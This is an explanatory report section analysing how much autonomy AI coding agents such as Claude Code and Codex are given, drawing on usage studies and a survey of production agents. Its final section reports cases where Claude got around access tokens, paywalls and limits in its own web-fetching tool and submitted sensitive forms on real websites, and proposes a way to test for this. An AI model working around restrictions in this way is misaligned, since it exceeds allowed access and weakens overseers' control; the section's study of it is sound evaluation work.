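A comparison of Claude Code with the ordinary chat service and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, is the closest thing to a manipulation test in these records. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) found that Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points more autonomy on the scale from 1 to 5. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest from a different mix of tasks. When the output was a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt.

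When the researchers looked only at sessions that used Sonnet, a difference of 0.26 points remained, or about 70% of the original. Without this restriction, a better model could have explained the difference, because 54% of Claude Code sessions used Opus, Anthropic's more capable family, compared with 10% of the others.

This is fairly good evidence that the product affects autonomy even when the model doesn't change. But people choose their product, and those who want to hand over a whole article may choose Claude Code for that reason. The scaffolds also differ, so Claude Code may be more capable than the chat service even with the same model. To find out whether the product itself was responsible, Anthropic would have to assign people to a product at random and score the quality of the work.

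The June edition also reports a correlation of 0.68 between autonomy and the amount of text Claude processed and generated, calculated across types of output. Building an app, for example, leaves more decisions to Claude than translating a text does, and it takes more computing. The type of task could determine both, so the correlation does not show that giving Claude more autonomy makes it use more computing.

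### The user's expertise

The person giving an instruction also affects how far an agent gets on it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. For each session, Claude listed the important decisions and attributed them to the user or to itself. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A single autonomy score would hide this division of labour, just as it would hide differences between a drone's functions.

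Each prompt led to about ten actions on average. The average was about eight when users kept control of execution and about 16 when Claude controlled the planning. A typical prompt led to five actions for users whom Claude rated as novices at the task and 12 for those it rated as experts.

Agents took 140% more unsupervised actions with expert users than with novices, but this comparison exaggerates the effect of expertise itself, because experts bring different work and may choose different models. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step on the five-level expertise scale added about 9% more actions, or about 41% over the four steps from novice to expert.

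Some circularity remains, because Claude judged expertise partly by how precisely users framed their instructions, and a precise instruction lets an agent continue longer without asking, whatever the user's expertise. Even so, the adjusted figure is a reason not to treat actions per prompt as a property of the agent alone.

### Limits that companies set

The Claude records come mostly from a single developer's products. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives a wider view. Its researchers surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025, concentrating on 86 systems already in use or in a pilot phase. Among the 60 systems whose builders reported how many steps they ran before a person had to intervene, 68% ran for at most ten and 47% for fewer than five.

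Teams often kept these runs short deliberately. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance, and only one let its agent explore without such constraints, inside a sandbox. Teams told Pan and colleagues that they limited steps because the problem was complex, the agent's plans were unpredictable and extra steps took time. The first two reasons are partly concerns about competence, so granted autonomy and self-sufficiency would tend to correlate in a survey like this one, as they do in road records.

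The 68% comes from 60 answers, so it could easily be off by 12 points in either direction. The participants came largely from agent conferences, an online course and the researchers' professional networks, and they described their own systems. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Agents have also improved a great deal since November 2025.

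OpenAI has published newer figures for Codex, its counterpart to Claude Code. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports a nearly tenfold rise during the first half of 2026 in the share of individual users who asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. In its summary of the research, OpenAI adds that in May over 70% of users requested a task that would take a person more than an hour, and links the shift towards harder tasks to improvements in Codex.

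Both figures describe what users asked for, not what Codex finished. They also rise if people use the product more. If 1% of everyone's requests are for very long tasks, someone who makes 10 requests has about a 10% chance of asking for at least one such task, and someone who makes 100 has about a 63% chance. The share of all requests that were for very long tasks would be a better guide to what people are willing to delegate.

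Johnston and colleagues also compare three groups with access to the same technology. Codex produced 99.8% of the text that OpenAI's workers generated with Codex and ChatGPT, compared with 63.3% for users at other organizations and 16.5% for individuals. They argue that if capability alone determined use, these shares would be similar, and that access to files, managers' expectations, skills and review procedures must also matter. The argument is sound but incomplete, because the groups also do different work and OpenAI places no limits on how much its staff use the tools. The share of text produced measures adoption, and Codex could produce all of a person's text while that person approved every action.

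More than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. Turn duration doesn't reflect this, because three agents that each run for 20 minutes do an hour of work in total, but the longest turn is still 20 minutes. The user also has less attention for each agent, like a person operating several robots, although each agent's approval settings may be the same as when it runs alone.

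### Agents that go around restrictions

All of these records rest on the assumption that an agent stays within the limits people set. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude did not, often because it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In some cases it reached data that a website had placed behind an access token or a fee, and in others it got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. It also submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. Anthropic reports minimal real-world impact from the cases it has found. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

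The autonomy an agent is granted can therefore differ from how it behaves. As with the startup where an AI agent approved the changes, the settings alone would not have revealed the difference, and a usage log might have shown only a long turn with no interruptions. Even a limit enforced by software may block only one route to a result, and an agent that finds another route has more freedom in practice than its developer intended.

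A less capable model might have stopped at the same restriction because it could not find a way around it, and would have looked more obedient. To separate willingness from ability, a tester could give several models the same blocked task, show each one a workaround, and state clearly that it may not be used. The share of attempts that used the workaround would then depend much less on skill at finding one.

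Anthropic's cases can't be used to calculate the rate at which Claude goes around restrictions, because they are examples and not a count of every time it met one. That count matters because an agent that does only simple work may never meet a restriction. If one agent meets 200 restrictions and goes around four, and another meets five and goes around one, the second has fewer violations but ten times the violation rate (20% compared with 2%).
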